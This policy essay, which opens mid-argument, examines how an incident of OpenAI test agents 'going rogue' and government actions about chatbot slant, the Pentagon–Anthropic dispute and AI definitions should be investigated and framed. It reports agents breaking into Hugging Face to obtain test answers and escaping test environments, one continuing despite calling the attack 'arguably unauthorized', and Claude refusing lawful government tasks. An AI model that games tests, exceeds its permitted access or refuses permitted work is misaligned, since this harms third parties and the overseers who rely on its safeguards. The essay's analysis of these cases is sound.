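The 20% figure is invented, and real runs may not be independent, especially if agents share what they find. But the example shows why a regulator would want to know both the rate and whether the safeguards were on. If the rate without safeguards were one in a million, she could reasonably worry much less.

Salvaggio concedes that a strict design stance fails too, partly because its supporters can treat anyone who asks what a model is trying to do as someone fooled into thinking the machine has real beliefs. His position is closer to the policy researchers' than his criticism of "radical intentionalists" might suggest. He wants investigators to ask what the model was trying to do and then where that "trying" came from.

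### One event, three requests for records

Suppose an investigator has to request records from OpenAI and her staff have given her three accurate-sounding descriptions of the event.

| Description | Records she would request | What those records could miss |
|---|---|---|
| **Motive:** the agents wanted the answers to their test and broke into another company to get them | The agents' messages and written reasoning, and any notes they left for other agents | Who reduced the safeguards, who saw the alerts, and how often other models behave this way |
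| **Model tendency:** agents with this training often looked for forbidden routes when they could not solve a task | Results from different stages of training, reports of earlier incidents, what training rewarded, and repeat tests with and without safeguards | Who knew about the tendency and whether they acted on it |
| **Company decision:** OpenAI ran the tests with reduced safeguards and resumed them after warnings | The approval for the restart, the alerts and who received them, safety policies, staff complaints, and the safety committee's minutes | Tendencies that nobody at the company had noticed |

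The records about motive are the hardest to interpret. In its written reasoning, one agent called the attack on Hugging Face "arguably unauthorized" but continued to pursue its goal. Others refused to take part, and one of them described what the rest were doing as "clearly unethical". A model's written reasoning can leave out what produced its behaviour, so an investigator would need further tests before concluding that only some agents had scruples, or that any of them acted on a deliberate value. She could, for example, run the refusing agents again with the same facts worded differently and see whether they still refused.

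The other two sets of records are most useful together. To prove negligence, a lawyer would want to show that OpenAI should have foreseen the attack, and earlier incidents involving its models are some of the best evidence for that. A report that agents had left the test environment in May would describe a model's behaviour, but combined with a list of its recipients, it would also be evidence against the company. A lawyer who asked only about management decisions might find the approval for the restart without learning how much reason the company had to refuse it.

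The attorneys general asked for all three kinds of record. Their letter covers the agents' notes, earlier intrusions and the unreleased model, as well as OpenAI's policies and staff concerns. They did not explicitly ask for the company's training methods, though their request for everything relating to the unreleased model probably includes those methods.

### Did the word change any inquiry?

So far there is only an argument that calling OpenAI's agents "rogue" could misdirect the investigations. Nothing in the public letters and reported demands suggests that the word led officials to overlook the company. Blumenthal used it repeatedly in his letter and still asked mainly about management. Hawley asked who is liable when AI goes "rogue", which resembles the question Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues warn against, since they think companies want investigators to treat liability as a great mystery.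 But he also asked for records of OpenAI's policies and called its leaders' conduct reckless. Both officials' attention to the company fits the experiments by Hou and colleagues, in which human-like wording had little or no effect on whom readers held responsible.

The letters are weaker evidence about how the inquiries will end. Investigators often ask for far more than they use, and an official who requested records about managers could still write a final report about dangerous machines. We also can't tell from the inquiries what officials would have asked if everyone had called the event a security failure from the start. The word "rogue" may also have helped prompt the inquiries, because a senator is more likely to investigate something that, as Blumenthal told reporters, "sounds like science fiction".

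The clearest case of a narrow investigation is the one OpenAI arranged with METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks. OpenAI described it as an assessment of "the model behavior observed during the incident". Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, report that the investigators found about 1,200 agents collaborating on the message board. But according to Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, the investigators acknowledged not covering how well the safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended, or how good OpenAI's own investigation was. These are largely what critics of the word "rogue" want investigated.

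The wording probably did not cause those gaps. METR and Redwood specialise in how models behave, and OpenAI used the security company CrowdStrike to check its findings about the intrusion. Hawley and Blumenthal both complained about the limits on the outside investigators, and Blumenthal cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI set the terms and provided data from only one week. A company that controls the records can narrow an investigation this way whatever anyone calls the agents, although an official with a subpoena can widen it again.

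Researchers could test the effect of the word "rogue" directly. They could give a few hundred lawyers and government investigators the same incident file, with the agents described as "rogue" in half the copies, and ask each person to list the first ten records they would request. If those who read "rogue" asked for fewer records about managers, that would support the critics' claim. Both versions would need to include the company's early warnings, because the officials who wrote to OpenAI in September already knew about them.

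## Have governments acted on mistaken beliefs about the values of AI models?

The officials who wrote to OpenAI were investigating a break-in. Other official actions start from a claim about what an AI model values, or about the values its maker gave it. These claims differ, and evidence for one may have little bearing on the other.

### Missouri and the ranking of presidents

On 9 July 2025, Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, sent demand letters to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta about their chatbots' answers to the prompt "Rank the last five presidents from best to worst, specifically regarding antisemitism." According to his office's *Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump*, ChatGPT, Meta AI and Gemini ranked Donald Trump last, although he had moved the US embassy to Jerusalem and signed the Abraham Accords. Bailey suspected the companies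 of deceiving consumers by advertising slanted products as neutral. He demanded records of how they select and censor inputs, and documents explaining why AI "appears to deliberately down rank" leaders like Trump.

The rankings came from MRC Free Speech America, a group that tracks what it regards as censorship by technology companies. Its researchers put the question to six chatbots. American Thinker's *'Show us the code'* (2025) reports that most ranked Trump last and one refused to answer. Bailey's statement does not list Microsoft's Copilot among the chatbots that ranked Trump last, but Microsoft still received a letter.

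The agreement between chatbots was probably not chance. If three chatbots each ranked five presidents at random, the chance of all three putting Trump last would be 1 in 125. The companies are competitors, but they train their models on much of the same public text, which is a simpler explanation than three separate decisions to demote the president. JTA's *Missouri’s top lawyer threatens tech companies after AI chatbots rank Trump low* reports that the chatbots cited the word "shylock" and the white nationalist Nick Fuentes, both of which had featured in news coverage of Trump. Any ranking has to put someone last, and people disagree about how to weigh such things. A historian might give the embassy more weight.

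Asking for records was a reasonable way to find out whether anyone at the companies had made such a decision. But Bailey had already called the answers "propaganda". Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* describes him as complaining, in effect, that the companies weren't censoring their models enough. A company that moved Trump up the list to satisfy Bailey would be deliberately building a political judgement into its product, which is what Bailey accused the companies of doing.

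### Measuring a political slant

Researchers can't establish a stable political slant from one prompt, so they often give a model a questionnaire. The popular Political Compass Test has 62 statements, each with four answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" and no neutral option. Chatbots often decline to pick an answer, and testers then add an instruction that they must.

In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), Paul Röttger and colleagues found that models' answers changed depending on how the testers forced a choice, and also when the researchers reworded the statements slightly or let the models reply in their own words. Suppose a chatbot discusses both sides of rent control in 95 out of 100 ordinary conversations and supports it in the other five. If an instruction to choose makes it agree every time, a questionnaire will record firm support for rent control that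 few users will ever see. Khan and colleagues gave a similar warning about surveys of models' cultural values.

Better tests have still found slants. Röttger and colleagues later built *IssueBench* (2025), a set of 2.49 million prompts on 212 political issues, modelled on the writing help that people actually request from chatbots. Slants were common, persisted across different requests and were very similar from one model to another. On a subset of issues, all the models were closer to Democratic than to Republican voters. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall (2025) instead had about 10,000 Americans judge answers from 24 models. Both Republicans and Democrats tended to see a left-wing slant, which shrank when the researchers told the models to be neutral.

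Bailey was therefore right to suspect that chatbots can have a consistent political slant. But a slant could come from the training text, the people who rated the model's answers, or a company's policy. Only the last requires someone to have intended the slant, and none requires a deliberate value in the model. A slant that shrinks after a one-line instruction is weak evidence of such a value.

### The order on "woke AI"

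President Trump's executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, signed two weeks after the Missouri letters, is more careful about whose values are involved. It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers may not intentionally encode partisan judgements in a model's outputs unless the user asks for those judgements or can readily see them.

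One of the order's examples is an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders. Google had already explained the best-known case in February 2024, saying it had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had failed to allow for requests where a range was plainly wrong. People at Google made a choice about values that caused the error, though they presumably didn't intend the inaccuracies. The order therefore has good reason to trace such pictures to a developer. But it is less neutral than the models it calls for, since it describes diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideological dogma and gives no conservative example.

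The focus on intention also misses slants that nobody encoded on purpose, which could include every slant that *IssueBench* measures. Guidance from the White House budget office in December 2025 relies largely on paperwork, such as the developer's usage policy and a summary of how it built and tested the model, along with a way for users to report bad outputs. Those documents can reveal what a company meant to do. To find an unintended slant, an agency would have to test the model on the tasks it uses the model for. If it uses a chatbot to summarise letters from the public, for example, it could swap "Republican" and "Democratic" in a few hundred letters and see whether the summaries become kinder or harsher.

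### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said his department's AI "will not be woke" and that it would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars", according to Tech Policy Press' *How to Think About the Anthropic Pentagon Dispute*. The department began requiring suppliers to permit any lawful use of their AI. Anthropic, which had supplied Claude to defence and intelligence agencies since 2024, agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In early March, Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label that bars a supplier from certain government work.

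Hegseth used two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. The first ruling was *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The second was *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), from the D.C. Circuit.

| | Section 3252, a defence procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
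|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or otherwise "manipulate" it |
| Ruling | Designation unlawful (California, 27 August 2026) | Designation upheld by two votes to one (D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026) |

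The government's case rested on a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation, and that the model could "drift" and get worse as the company introduced new data. Anthropic answered with evidence that a deployed model does not change on its own, and that the company cannot access, alter or shut down a model once it is running on the department's systems. Nobody rebutted this. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future version, and conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

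According to the California court, that left only a claim that the government could not trust Anthropic, and the government distrusted it largely because of the company's public criticism. The court found that officials had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech and had no articulable basis for thinking that the company would sabotage its own product. The day after Hegseth's formal decision, Michael had emailed Anthropic about the contract, saying "we are very close here".

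The D.C. Circuit was applying a broader law, and its majority did not think motive mattered. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the judges as accepting that Anthropic may act with "noble intentions" but finding that the legal definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The company shapes each new version of Claude through training, and the department cannot keep using an old version for ever. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, read "manipulate" in light of nearby words such as "sabotage" and concluded that the law covers deception, not a supplier's open insistence on its terms.

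The two courts also interpreted the same events differently. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the majority's answer to the free-speech claim, which was that Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI for years, that the department gave it a contract anyway in July 2025, and that the department acted only when the company refused a contract term. The California court pointed out that officials had accepted Anthropic's restrictions for two years and had given it high-level security clearance, which suggested to the court that the restrictions alone could not explain the punishment.

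On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The second designation stands for now.

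### Was anything overattributed to Claude?

Anthropic's managers hold deliberate values and have tried to train some of them into Claude, so officials were right to see a connection between the managers' values and the model. The D.C. Circuit's opinion describes Claude's constitution and quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that training on it gives the model an "identity, character, values, and personality". A judge who takes that description literally might expect Claude to refuse a military order on principle.

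The two restrictions in dispute were terms of a contract. The California court found that Anthropic could neither enforce them by technical means nor see how the department used the model. National security customers had a separate version, Claude Gov, whose monitoring software could record risk scores but could not intervene or send the scores to Anthropic. Anthropic says that its constitution is for general-access models and that some specialised models don't fully fit it, so the constitution is a poor guide to what Claude Gov would refuse.

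The government's best evidence is that Claude has refused official work. The D.C. Circuit says that built-in restrictions stopped tasks for government users more than once. In 2025, for example, the ordinary commercial model refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and the California record contains no sign that the agency suspected malice. Even so, an analysis in Lawfare granted that Claude raised some real concerns about reliability, while arguing that the designation went beyond what the law allowed.

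Reliability is something the department can test, and it already does. It and its contractors evaluate every new Claude model before using it. Testing has limits, though. Suppose a new version wrongly refuses one lawful request in 10,000. The chance that 1,000 test prompts would all miss the fault is:

0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 90%

The testers would need about 30,000 prompts for a 95% chance of seeing the fault once. A deliberately hidden fault would be even harder to find, because it might appear only under conditions they never tried. This is a fair reason to worry about any AI supplier. As the California court pointed out, many suppliers of defence software could add an unwanted function undetected.

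Officials overattributed twice, though neither case concerned Claude's morals. In his memo, Michael attributed to the deployed model an ability to drift that, according to the evidence, it lacks, and to the company a hostile motive that the record does not support. *In Claude We Trust?* (Thayer, 2026) makes a better argument for the government, which is that no company should dictate the terms of war. That argument is about who holds power, and it would be just as strong if Claude were ordinary software. Anthropic's lawyer replied in court that a government can decline to buy a product it dislikes (Bloomberg Law, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026).

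### Does the UN's definition leave people out?

A definition of AI can also carry assumptions about who is in charge. In July 2026, an international scientific panel set up by the United Nations published a preliminary report that describes AI as "machine systems that, broadly speaking, perceive, learn and act". Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, compares this with earlier official definitions:

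| Definition | Mentions "human-defined" objectives | Says that systems are "designed" |
|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | Yes | Yes |
| OECD, 2023 | No, only "explicit or implicit" objectives | No |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | No, only "explicit or implicit" objectives | Yes |
| UN panel, 2026 | No mention of objectives | No |

The wording supports his main point, since the panel's definition doesn't mention people and "perceive, learn and act" could describe an animal. But he goes too far in saying that the panel treats experience and data as interchangeable. Its phrase, "experience represented by data", at least distinguishes the two.

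Whether the omission matters depends on the rest of the document. Salvaggio quotes the panel's statement that the main causes of harm are "design and deployment decisions". He thinks the definition undermines that statement and will lead policies that borrow it to overlook developers. The EU AI Act is a reason to doubt this. Its definition of an AI system doesn't mention developers either, but the Act defines "provider" and "deployer" separately and gives both legal duties. A definition of AI mainly settles which systems a rule covers, and lawmakers can name the responsible people elsewhere in the law. The danger is greater in a report that doesn't name them elsewhere and that readers may quote for its definition alone.

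### Laws about what AI is

Some American legislators want to settle the status of AI systems by statute. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws against treating AI, animals or features of the landscape as legal persons. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in September 2025, would go further by declaring AI systems "nonsentient" and barring them from marrying, owning property or managing companies. It would also hold owners, users and developers responsible for the harm their systems cause, and labelling a system "aligned" or "ethically trained" would not excuse them.

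The sponsors mainly aim to keep responsibility with people, and their concern has a precedent. In 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most advanced robots "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they caused. More than 150 experts in robotics, law and ethics signed an open letter against the idea, arguing that it overestimated what robots could do. Many also feared that it would let manufacturers escape liability. The Commission did not take up the proposal.

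Declaring that AI cannot feel is harder to justify. A vote cannot establish whether something is sentient, and a state that had written the answer into law might be slow to consider new evidence. The declaration is also unnecessary for the bill's purpose, because sentience and legal personhood are separate matters. A corporation, for example, is a legal person even though it feels nothing. A legislature convinced that an AI system could suffer could forbid cruelty to it without making it a legal person, as it does for dogs because they feel pain, and still make its owner pay for the damage it does.

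### Which acts would change?

Distinguishing a chatbot's slant from its maker's intentions would change the Missouri letters most. Bailey would have to drop the suggestion of deliberate down-ranking until he had evidence of it. He could still ask whether a company knew of a slant while advertising its chatbot as neutral. Consumer protection law fits that part of his case best. The executive order could keep its rule for developers, but agencies would need to add tests for unintended slants.

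Correcting the mistakes about Anthropic has already helped to undo one designation, since the California court found no technical danger peculiar to Claude and no sign of planned sabotage. It would not undo the other, because the D.C. Circuit's majority treated the company's motives as irrelevant. Its ruling required only that Anthropic shapes how Claude behaves, which it does. Anyone who objects to that ruling has to argue about the meaning of "manipulate", as Henderson did, or ask Congress to narrow the law.

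The UN panel could meet Salvaggio's objection by adding a few words to say that people design, train and deploy these systems. If Ohio deleted the word "nonsentient" from its bill, the same people would still have to pay when an AI system caused harm.
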